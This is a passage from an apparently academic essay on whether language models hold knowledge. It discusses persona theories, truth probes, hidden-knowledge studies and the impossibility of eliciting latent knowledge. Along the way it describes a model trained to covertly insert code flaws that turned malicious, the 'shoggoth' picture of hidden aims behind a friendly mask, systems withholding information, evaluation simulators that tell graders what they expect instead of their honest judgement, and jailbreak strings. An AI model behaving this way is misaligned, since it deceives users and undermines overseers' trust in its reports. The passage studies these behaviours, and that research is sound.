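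Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took a similar view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), describing chatbots as playing parts. Beckmann and Butlin point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that this view could be taken to deny that a user is talking to any individual, because the network is very unlike an individual agent and the characters are short-lived products of role-play.

The example of the obscure botanist shows that such a character can get a settled opinion from a random draw. Before the program printed "Leeds", nothing in the network strongly favoured that town. If Alice regenerates the reply, the speaker may be just as sure that the botanist was born in York. But once "Leeds" is in the conversation, later text will tend to agree with it, because speakers rarely change their story from one paragraph to the next.

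### Learning from a speaker who does not exist

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who take a chatbot's words seriously are usually not deluded, even if the speaker is only a character. On this account, they are playing a game of make-believe in which they imagine, without believing, that someone is speaking to them.

Mallory's main example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. If she had taken the program for an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. Mallory finds it more likely that she wanted privacy to type about personal matters, and that ELIZA moved her as a death on stage moves a theatregoer. The story is too brief to show who is right, but it is weaker evidence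 of delusion than Weizenbaum thought.

People can learn real facts from make-believe. A teacher who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her pupils to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. We imagine asking a question and getting an answer, although the calculator intends nothing, and we learn the sum because its outputs are reliably correct. We can also imagine that a Ouija board is answering us, but we can't learn facts from it because its messages don't reliably match the truth. When a phone's assistant gives "Ouagadougou" as the capital of Burkina Faso, whether the user can trust this depends on how the system produces its answers.

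This weakens the argument for a hidden knower, since Alice can learn where Burundi is from something that doesn't know it, provided that its answers depend reliably on the facts. Mallory's claim that make-believe is the normal attitude is less convincing. He treats mass delusion as the only alternative, but someone may literally believe that a chatbot knows geography without taking it for a person. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT far higher for capacities such as knowing and reasoning than for experience. Mallory also assumes that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, which Stone and Stojnić give good reasons to reject. His account of learning doesn't need this assumption, because audiences also learn from actors, whose sentences are meaningful.

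### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, develop the idea of a character into a hypothesis about training. They claim that a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, which they call "personas", based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, and users of the finished product mainly interact with that persona.

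To predict a story, a network has to keep track of what the characters think. Marks and colleagues give an example from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that David wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that continues this story well must use information that Linda lacks. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about Linda's beliefs, and about the Assistant's, even if ascribing beliefs to the network is risky.

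Their best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into computer code without telling the user, and in conversations unrelated to code, it began to express a desire to harm people. When the prompts in the training data asked for flawed code, the effect disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give the answers in the training data. Someone who inserts security flaws into code is probably malicious, unless they are following instructions.

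In another of these experiments, a model trained on archaic names for birds gave the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues suggest that the old names made the network more likely to portray the Assistant as living in the nineteenth century, when 38 was for a time the right number. A list of bird names seems unlikely to have erased the modern number from the network. If they are right, the model gave a false answer because the character had changed, not because the network had lost the information.

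Odd remarks by chatbots also make more sense if the Assistant draws on human characters. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running vending machines, promised to make a delivery to a customer in person and described its own clothes as a blue blazer and a red tie.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. Anthropic describes a study in which researchers recorded the internal activity of three openly available models as they played 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The researchers found a very similar pattern in models that had only been through pretraining, where the assistant end was associated with human therapists, consultants and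 coaches. When they pushed the finished models' activity away from that end, the models took on other identities more readily, and some invented human life stories. This supports the claim that later training builds on a character type that already exists. But Marks and colleagues warn that what a network keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than what it learns later, which would make their hypothesis look better supported than it is.

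### Mistakes that no person would make

Some chatbot output is unlike anything a human character would say. Models capable of advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its intermediate reasoning, but began its answer by calling it incorrect, then apologised and called it true. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine a character whom such strings would persuade.

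Marks and colleagues think the network is still portraying the Assistant in these cases, but doing it badly. They compare this to a novel in which a character says water boils at 50°C. Whether the author wanted the character to be wrong or believes the false figure, the line is an attempt to portray the character. It would be different if the author had chosen the number to send readers a coded message, and only behaviour of that kind would count against their hypothesis. They suggest that Haiku contradicted itself because the network had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions.

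Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they make the hypothesis hard to refute. If humanlike behaviour supports it and strange behaviour only shows that the network portrays the character badly, very little that a chatbot says could count against it. The experiments on flawed code are better evidence, because the hypothesis implies that a small change to the prompts should make a large difference, and it does. Even with these experiments, Marks and colleagues are mostly explaining results that other researchers had already published.

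The example about boiling water also applies to Alice. When a chatbot says something false, she can't tell from the sentence whether the network has the wrong information or is portraying someone who does.

### Shoggoths, engines and masks

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything a chatbot does. The answer depends on what, if anything, besides the character shapes the chatbot's behavior.

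A popular internet image shows a shoggoth, a monstrous alien creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiling mask. The mask is the friendly assistant and the monster is the network. Taken seriously, the image means that the network is an agent that plays the assistant to pursue its own aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has used the similar image of an alien actress, who need not think like any of the people she plays. On this view there is a hidden knower, and it may know much more than the character says. If so, some of the same aims and beliefs should appear in very different roles, and in unusual situations the system should sometimes do things that make no sense for the character.

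On the view at the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulation engine. Marks and colleagues compare it to an operating system that runs the characters but has no aims of its own. If printing "no" would save the network from permanent shutdown but the character would say something else, those who hold this view expect the network to print what the character would say. They also expect a very capable network to reproduce a mediocre character's mistakes. In the strictest version, the Assistant's preferences would have no effect on text in which the Assistant is not speaking.

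Others doubt that there is any single entity behind the characters, and describe a language model as "masks all the way down". On this view, the Assistant is the mask that training has made easiest to reach, and a model that plays a shoggoth has only put on another mask. If they are right, no set of beliefs or goals should stay the same across every role. One objection is that masks can't compute anything, so there must be an actor underneath. The same network does the computing for every character, but it can do this without having beliefs or aims, so the objection doesn't establish that there is an actor.

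Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between the shoggoth and the engine, in which the network has a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray a liar who knows what happened. Or it might usually portray someone whose knowledge extends to 2025, and switch to someone whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies or decides to keep anything from Alice, but the system still withholds information that it has.

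When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it produced lines of technical data instead of a poem, as if the sentence had come from a file in a programmer's notebook. If an agent with its own aims were always at work behind the character, it would probably have shown some sign of those aims here.

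In the other test, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and the network has to fill in how the coin landed. In one variant, heads meant a probability problem about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The network continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Marks and colleagues found the same preference for the more agreeable task across 50 variants, while the network with only pretraining typically gave each result about a 50% probability. The Assistant's preferences seem to affect the text even though the coin toss is part of the user's message.

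The coin test is evidence against the view that the engine is strictly neutral. But it does not show that there is an alien agent, because the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the rest of what the network writes. The poem test does not rule out an agent that hides until it has a reason to act, because such an agent would have produced the same technical data. Marks and colleagues conclude that these observations do little to decide between the views.

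### Could the character be the knower?

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the character itself may have a mind. They rely on interpretationism and explain their argument with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum plays a bard at her court. Callum can predict what the queen will do from her wish to keep order. But he can predict it at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who has ideas about the queen and wants the game to go on, so there is no need to count the queen as an additional mind.

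Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because it has no player like Roberta. In their view, the network has no coherent psychology of its own, so it has no beliefs that could replace the character's. They also deny that users merely project a mind onto the character, the way the castaway Chuck does with Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face, in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who disagree about a chatbot's character can ask it something and see who was right, whereas nothing would correct two castaways' separate guesses about what Wilson thought.

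This argument works only if there is no shoggoth, meaning no actor behind the character. As evidence against one, Keeling and Street cite the tendency of models to produce unintelligible technical data outside conversations, and add that several copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one conversation. The point about copies fits badly with their view that identical copies of a model could preserve the continuity of a character's mental life. It is unclear why the copies could not also preserve an actor's. Their point is stronger when the system switches to a different model.

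### Other candidates for the knower

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a chatbot's character lasts through a conversation. Computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each handle one step of the same exchange. He thinks little connects these steps except the written record, much as medical notes connect a patient's appointments with different doctors. If he is right, the character that told Alice about Burundi no longer exists when she asks about Kenya.

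Chalmers thinks that something does last through a conversation, and he calls it a *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over from the one before. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the hardware is. He is looking for an entity that really produces the replies, persists through the conversation, forms a unified system, and has coherent beliefs and desires (or at least quasi-beliefs) that match those it appears to have. He rejects the bare model because it behaves very differently in different conversations and doesn't change during any of them. He rejects a particular computer because one conversation may use many computers and one computer may handle many conversations. He chooses a thread over a single virtual instance because some products switch between models partway through a conversation.

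Beckmann and Butlin agree that Birch overlooks how a network draws on the results of its earlier computations as well as the written record. To predict the token that follows the first 101, Llama 3 70B uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from the first 100 positions. Some of what these channels carry resembles an intention. Researchers who asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" found that a signal for "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the new line and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

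If another copy of the same model takes over at that point, it reads the conversation so far and reconstructs nearly the same internal states. A different model would form its own states and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a new mind takes over when the model changes and they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates based on personas, by which they mean stable characters that recur across conversations. A long conversation can push a model from its usual assistant persona into one that claims to be conscious. On the *instance-persona* view, this change replaces one mind with another. On the *model-persona* view, a persona is a single mind wherever the same model adopts it, so the same assistant is talking to many people at once. They don't choose among these two candidates and the virtual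 instance.

To see how the candidates differ, suppose that Alice tells BOT that a border crossing closed this morning, while another user tells BOT that it is open. If BOT takes both of them at their word, the candidates would believe different things:

| Candidate | What it is | What it would believe about the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, which is the same in every conversation | Nothing new, because neither message changes its parameters |
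| Virtual instance | The model running on one conversation | In Alice's conversation, that the crossing is closed |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, possibly of different models | The same, even after a change of model |
| Instance-persona | One persona's part of one conversation | That it is closed, until another persona replaces it |
| Model-persona | One persona of one model, in all its conversations | That it is closed in one conversation and open in the other |

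The last answer looks like a contradiction. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind with many branches could believe different things in each one, as a person can at different times. This is coherent, but it makes "BOT knows that the crossing is closed" a poor guide to what BOT will tell anyone else.

The choice matters much less for the fact that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. That fact comes from pretraining, so every conversation with the same model draws on the same parameters. Even so, a particular character may say something about such a fact that is very different from what those parameters contain.

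### The flat-earther

Suppose Alice tells a chatbot to play a man who believes that the Earth is flat. She asks how far it is around the Earth, and he replies that the question makes no sense because the Earth is a disc. When she tells the chatbot to drop the role and asks again, it answers that the distance is about 40,000 kilometres. The network's parameters are the same for both answers. If she had judged the network by the man's words, she would have concluded that it lacked a figure it produced a moment later.

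The network may even need accurate information to play a flat-earther well. If Alice objects that ships disappear over the horizon from the bottom up, a convincing flat-earther must have an answer, and a network that has learned how people argue about the shape of the Earth can supply one. In Linda's story, the network similarly had to use a fact that Linda didn't know.

The helpful assistant who gives the figure of 40,000 kilometres is also a character, and the network produces that reply in the same way as the flat-earther's. The assistant's answer is good evidence that the network contains the information, but it does not show that anything inside the system believed it and was only pretending while the flat-earther was speaking. Researchers have started to investigate this by comparing models' internal states in and out of such roles.

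If there is an actor behind the flat-earther, it may be another character rather than something alien. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish superficial roles from the personas beneath them. A helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the villain more thoroughly does not. The flat-earther may likewise be a role that the assistant persona is playing.

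Roles can also make a model seem to know more than it does. If Alice asks the model to answer as the world's leading authority on the obscure botanist, it will probably give a birthplace in a very assured tone, but the instruction adds nothing to what the network learned in training. Mallory points out that Sherlock Holmes's intelligence depended on what his author, Arthur Conan Doyle, knew. A change of role can still bring out information that a network already has, as it may have done for the user in janus's story. To find out what a model contains, Alice would have to compare its answers in several roles and check them against the facts. Even if no character mentioned something, she couldn't be sure it was missing, since there are always more roles to try.

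## Whether models hold knowledge they do not express

A user can find out what a model contains only by asking it questions. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also record the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, and check whether those numbers differ between true and false sentences. They often do, and several research groups have concluded that models know more than their answers show.

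### How a probe works

A network computes a vector for every token at every layer. To study a statement, researchers usually take the vector at its last token, because by then the network has processed the whole statement. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that turns the vector into a score. The most common kind computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of their products, number by number, and b is a constant. The result p lies between 0 and 1, and researchers read it as the probability that the statement is true.

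Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. If "Burundi is south of Rwanda" produces the vector (1.5, 0.5), then w · h is 2.5 and p is about 0.92. If "Uganda is south of Rwanda" produces (0.2, 1.4), then w · h is −1 and p is about 0.27. The weights define a direction, and a statement scores higher the further its vector lies in that direction. Researchers fit w and b to statements they have labelled true or false, leaving the network's own parameters unchanged, then test the probe on new statements.

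Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on internal states in "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023). Without using labels, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to about 1, since exactly one of the two is true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that large models represent truth roughly as a direction, and Kenneth Li and colleagues made models more truthful by pushing their internal states along such a direction, as Sturgeon, Africa and Black recount in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

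People took these results for a sense of truth inside the models, but the methods may have found another property that goes along with truth. A probe that works on subjects it was not trained on can't simply have memorised which cities lie in which countries, and Burns and colleagues gave their method no labels showing which statements were true, so it could not have copied the answers from them. But true statements are often more probable as text than made-up false ones, and more people accept them. Negating a familiar truth also turns a statement most people accept into one most people don't, so a method that looks for opposite scores could find acceptance instead of truth.

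A successful probe therefore directly supports only the claim that researchers can decode some information from the network. The claim that the network uses this information when it produces text needs further evidence. As the thermostat suggests, a system may also use information without believing it. Even if some of a network's states are beliefs, someone who infers a hidden knower still has to show that a single subject holds them.

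### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Sorting single statements into true and false is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. A network may register that "Uganda is south of Rwanda" is doubtful without containing the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test, in which a model has to score the right answers to a question above the wrong ones. They define its knowledge of a fact as

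K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

A model with K = 1 has full knowledge of the fact in this sense, while random scoring gives a K of about 0.5. Different wordings of the right answer count separately, because a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the researchers tested only one wording of each question to save computation.

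K depends on where the scores come from. *External* scores use only the network's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "correct" when someone proposes it. *Internal* scores can use anything the network computes along the way, and here they come from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score gives a clearly higher K than the best external one.

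One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers compared six candidate answers in Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
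| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When the score is the model's probability of generating the answer, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. When the model judges proposed answers, K is 5/8, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" not counted as a win. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1.

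Even so, the probe scores both correct answers below 0.5. If the scores were probabilities, each answer would be more likely wrong than right. "Volvo" also scores barely higher than "BMW Group". Full knowledge in this sense requires only that correct answers rank above incorrect ones, a much weaker condition than the outright belief required by the traditional analysis of knowledge.

In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about whom someone had married, who had written a book, which company made a product and which record label represented a musician. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, used another language model to grade them, and added the right answer if it was not among them. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe ranked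 the answers better than any external score did.

The gap averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so if the best external score ordered 50 of 100 pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ordered 70 correctly. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large, the gap was 12.5%.

A trained probe might have learned some facts itself, so the researchers kept the people and things in its training questions out of the test. Classifiers trained on the words alone, without the network's later computations, were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a probe on internal states was right 64% of the time. The researchers also used models' own mistakes as the false examples, since a probe trained on implausible falsehoods might learn only which answers are likely as text.

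For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though it never appeared in the samples. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that later training may be one cause, because it can concentrate the model's probability on a single answer and leave almost none for a correct alternative.

They compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue. Bob may be unable to think of an author's name but still recognise it when Alice mentions it. Bob does the recognising himself, though, whereas here a probe built by researchers does it. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer is closer to what Bob does. This worked better than the other external scores for every model, and it is much of the reason Llama's gap was so small. Some of the information is therefore hidden only from people who ask the model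 to come up with an answer unaided.

The amount of hidden knowledge is also modest in absolute terms. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, or to 32% when the researchers added correct answers missing from the samples. Even then, the probe scored a wrong answer highest for most questions, so although the models hold some knowledge they do not output, they mostly lack the answers to questions about obscure spouses and record labels.

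### Mistakes that look like recall

Another kind of probe is meant to detect whether a model has an answer at all. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) counts a question as known if all of several sampled answers are right, and as unknown if all are wrong. Probes accurately distinguished the two groups. A system with such a probe might warn Alice that it had no basis for an answer before giving her the botanist's invented birthplace. Even when a model has some basis for an answer, the answer may be false.

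Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They call a made-up answer an unassociated hallucination when nothing about the name points to it, as with the botanist's birthplace. If a model outputs that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the mistake comes from an association the network has learned, because text about Obama mentions Chicago very often. They call this an associated hallucination.

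Researchers gave two models 12,293 questions based on facts in Wikidata, an open database. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the network from drawing on the name in the question and measured how far its output probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the mistake as associated. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones.

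The best probe for Llama scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen unassociated mistake 93% of the time, but above an associated mistake only 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probability of the answer was less accurate, at 86% for unassociated mistakes and 49% for associated ones. After the researchers trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong, it declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind but only 33% of the associated kind. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a network is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true.

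Some of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the mistakes. They selected those that depend on the name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so these mistakes were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this, and point out that the two also look alike in parts of the network that they did not use for sorting. The probes' weak performance is harder to attribute to the sorting, because a clear signal of truth should have separated the two groups however the researchers chose them.

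Alice should worry most about famous subjects. She has good reason to expect right answers about them, but they are also where most associated mistakes occur, and those are the hardest to detect from inside the model. Associated mistakes made up only 1% of Llama's answers about the people and things with the fewest Wikipedia readers, but 14% of its answers about the most popular ones. Unassociated mistakes fell from 94% to 34%.

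This result may not contradict *Inside-Out*, because the two studies made different comparisons. Gekhman and colleagues compared rival answers to the same question, and trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, such as a correct one about Obama with a wrong one about somebody else. Gekhman and colleagues had warned that a probe trained this way may learn to detect whether a model has an answer instead of whether the answer is right, which is roughly what Cheang and colleagues found. In the Volvo example, the probe favoured the right company even though the model's mistake also looks like one based on an association, between "B58" and "BMW". But a single example, chosen for illustration, can't show how often that happens.

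### What changes inside a model that plays a role

A network told to play a flat-earther outputs falsehoods. If its internal states still mark those statements as false, the role has changed its output but little about those states. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin in 1882. They wrote false statements that each character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and other false statements on similar subjects that the character would have rejected. They adjusted the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

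The models were good at role-play. Given a detailed description of a character, Llama 3.3 70B always answered questions about the character's name, birthplace and occupation in that role. Further training on 300 answers in character also made its general outlook more convincing, but raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers wrote one of these beliefs as the model's own answer and then objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by the claim only 14% of the time.

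More thorough training had larger effects. In one method, researchers write a short account of a character's outlook, train the model on answers that fit it, and then train it on the character's descriptions of itself. This raised the probe's scores by 0.12, and the model defended the period's beliefs 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models that narrow training had made broadly malicious, like the one trained on flawed code. In the Llama version, the probe's scores for false statements that denied atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements it was challenged on. The two models defended false statements at similar rates, but the probe's scores had risen more than twice as much in the malicious one, a difference that the answers alone would not reveal.

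One result raises doubts about what the probe measures. With Llama, the period's false beliefs scored 0.43 after the lighter training. That training had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, far above the average falsehood. Perhaps Llama's original training data included many old texts that assert them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe's scores together with the model's behaviour.

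Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much bigger changes during role-play. They first told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. After a few exchanges, a probe that had separated true answers from false ones scored the false ones higher. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new one on data that included examples from opposite day.

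The new probe failed in other conversations. In one, the script had the model claim to be conscious. In another, the script had it start by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and end by calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about these subjects as factual, while its scores for basic science had hardly changed. When a script had the model argue for and against its own consciousness, the scores swung each time it changed sides. A science fiction story with similar content had far less effect, so it seems to matter that the model has apparently made the claims itself.

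It is unclear why the two groups got such different results. Sturgeon and colleagues used scientific and historical claims that are widely discussed in modern text. Lampinen and colleagues used claims about the model itself and about mystical powers, after long conversations. Their paper also mentions the idea that a truth direction could form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If that is right, a probe partly detects what kind of text the network is continuing, which a conversation full of strange claims would change.

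Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play and doubt that they are changes of belief. They also retested Burns and colleagues' method, and it usually did worse than chance on questions about the subject of a long conversation. This is a serious problem for using probes as lie detectors, because a probe that works on short questions may fail after a chatbot has spent an hour agreeing with a user's delusions.

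Sturgeon and colleagues' results fit the idea that a network keeps much the same information whichever role it plays. An agent behind those roles would also have aims, but none of these experiments tested for them.

### What a model is ready to put into words

Most of this research first decodes information and then tests whether the network uses it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic started with the effects instead, developing a method they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the method averages an internal activation's effect on later outputs across many contexts to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

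The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Once the concept "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent, depending on the task. When they stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more demanding abilities.

This is better evidence that the model uses a representation than a successful probe is, because the method selects representations by their effects and the researchers then tested what happens without them. A representation of France that serves many tasks also resembles a belief more than a stock phrase does. But if Claude can recall simple facts without the J-space, a network might produce "Burundi" without using the part of its processing that supports flexible reasoning.

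The J-space is also of little use for studying answers that a model fails to produce in 1,000 attempts, because it consists of what the model is ready to put into words. But researchers can use it to find concepts that affect an answer without appearing in it, such as "France" when the answer is "euro".

The name comes from a theory of the human brain, according to which we become conscious of information when it is available throughout a "global workspace". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces its work by contrasting brain activity that people can describe and control with processing they never notice. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) responded to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Information could be available to a model for many tasks without any accompanying experience, so whether the model is conscious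 is a separate question.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling a representation in a language model belief-like. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be right reasonably often about things the model has had a chance to learn. *Coherence* requires the representations to fit together, so that a high score for a statement goes with a low score for its negation. *Uniformity* requires the same kind of representation to work across different subjects. *Use* requires the network to rely on the representation when producing outputs.

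The probes in these experiments are fairly accurate, at least on short factual questions, but they do not work uniformly across topics. After a long conversation, Lampinen and colleagues could separate true answers about physics from false ones using a direction in the network's activations, but the same direction misclassified answers about chakras. The network may have a uniform representation of truth that researchers have not yet isolated, but someone would have to find it before using it as evidence.

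The condition of use is hard for hidden knowledge to meet. If Gemma almost never generates "Volvo Buses" when asked, the information that favours this answer has little influence on its output. The better hidden the information is, the weaker the case for calling it a belief, unless it has effects elsewhere. It may have such effects, since Gemma was better at judging proposed answers than at generating them. A person's beliefs can likewise affect what they recognise before they affect what they can recall.

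Li and colleagues pushed a model's internal states along a truth direction and its answers changed, which is also evidence that the model uses that direction. This evidence is not conclusive, because the push may put the network into states it would never enter on its own. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The strongest evidence would come from removing a representation that arises in normal operation and correctly predicting which answers get worse.

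If a network's representation of Burundi's position met all four conditions, that would be a good reason to say that *something* has a belief about Burundi. But the conditions apply to representations and don't identify the believer, which could be the network, the virtual instance in Alice's conversation or the assistant character. To show that one subject holds this belief and thousands of others, researchers would have to find that the beliefs work together, for instance by jointly guiding what the system does in pursuit of the same aims. A 40% gap between what a probe ranks correctly and what a model outputs is not evidence of that, because a store of information can be hard to search whether or not it belongs to anyone.

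### Why training cannot guarantee honest reports

If an advanced system had beliefs about matters that people can't check, developers would want it to report them. Researchers call the problem of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee success.

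They first distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the system's own best guess, so that answering y to a question about Y is honest when

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′,

where P stands for the system's own probabilities and o for what it observes. A football referee who relies on assistants that are nearly always right, and calls a player offside because they made a rare mistake, is honest but not truthful.

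In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, developers train a system to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, a system that reports its own judgement will earn full marks, and so will one that predicts what the engineer would decide. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator. The two systems give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method based only on behaviour, with no bias between systems that perform equally well, may produce either one.

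If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that the system can learn, copying them earns more reward than answering honestly, so every system that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. Developers can avoid this stronger result by correcting their markers' habitual errors, but the weaker one remains as long as the markers would make mistakes in some situation outside training.

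The title suggests more than the theorem proves. Training may still produce an honest system, and the theorem gives no probability that it won't. Friedl and colleagues also make the idealising assumptions that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. They call a system "capable" if it responds in the best possible way to any change in its environment, which no real chatbot does. Because they represent the system's beliefs as a model of causes and effects, they assume that it has beliefs, and their argument can't be used to show that BOT has any.

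The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues recommend studying them. But probes face a similar difficulty. Researchers have to train a probe, or at least test it, on statements whose truth they already know. On those statements, a probe for what is true and a probe for what well-informed people would call true give the same scores. The two would differ on questions that nobody can yet answer. Hidden knowledge would be most useful for those questions, but researchers have no way to tell from them which probe they have built.

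## Whether a model's answers fit together as a knower's would

If Bob knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he can use that fact in many ways. He gives the same answer when Alice rewords the question, directs her south from Rwanda to get there, and will bet on it at decent odds. If he told her on Monday that the country south of Rwanda was Burundi and on Tuesday that it was Uganda, she would suspect that he was guessing. Researchers can check a model in a similar way by comparing its answers with one another. This doesn't require access to the network's internal states, so they can test commercial models as well as open ones.

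### When a model fails an easy question

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. The tutor begins to suspect that he cheated or memorised the answers. Critics of language models often reason in the same way, and Grzankowski and colleagues set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
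2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

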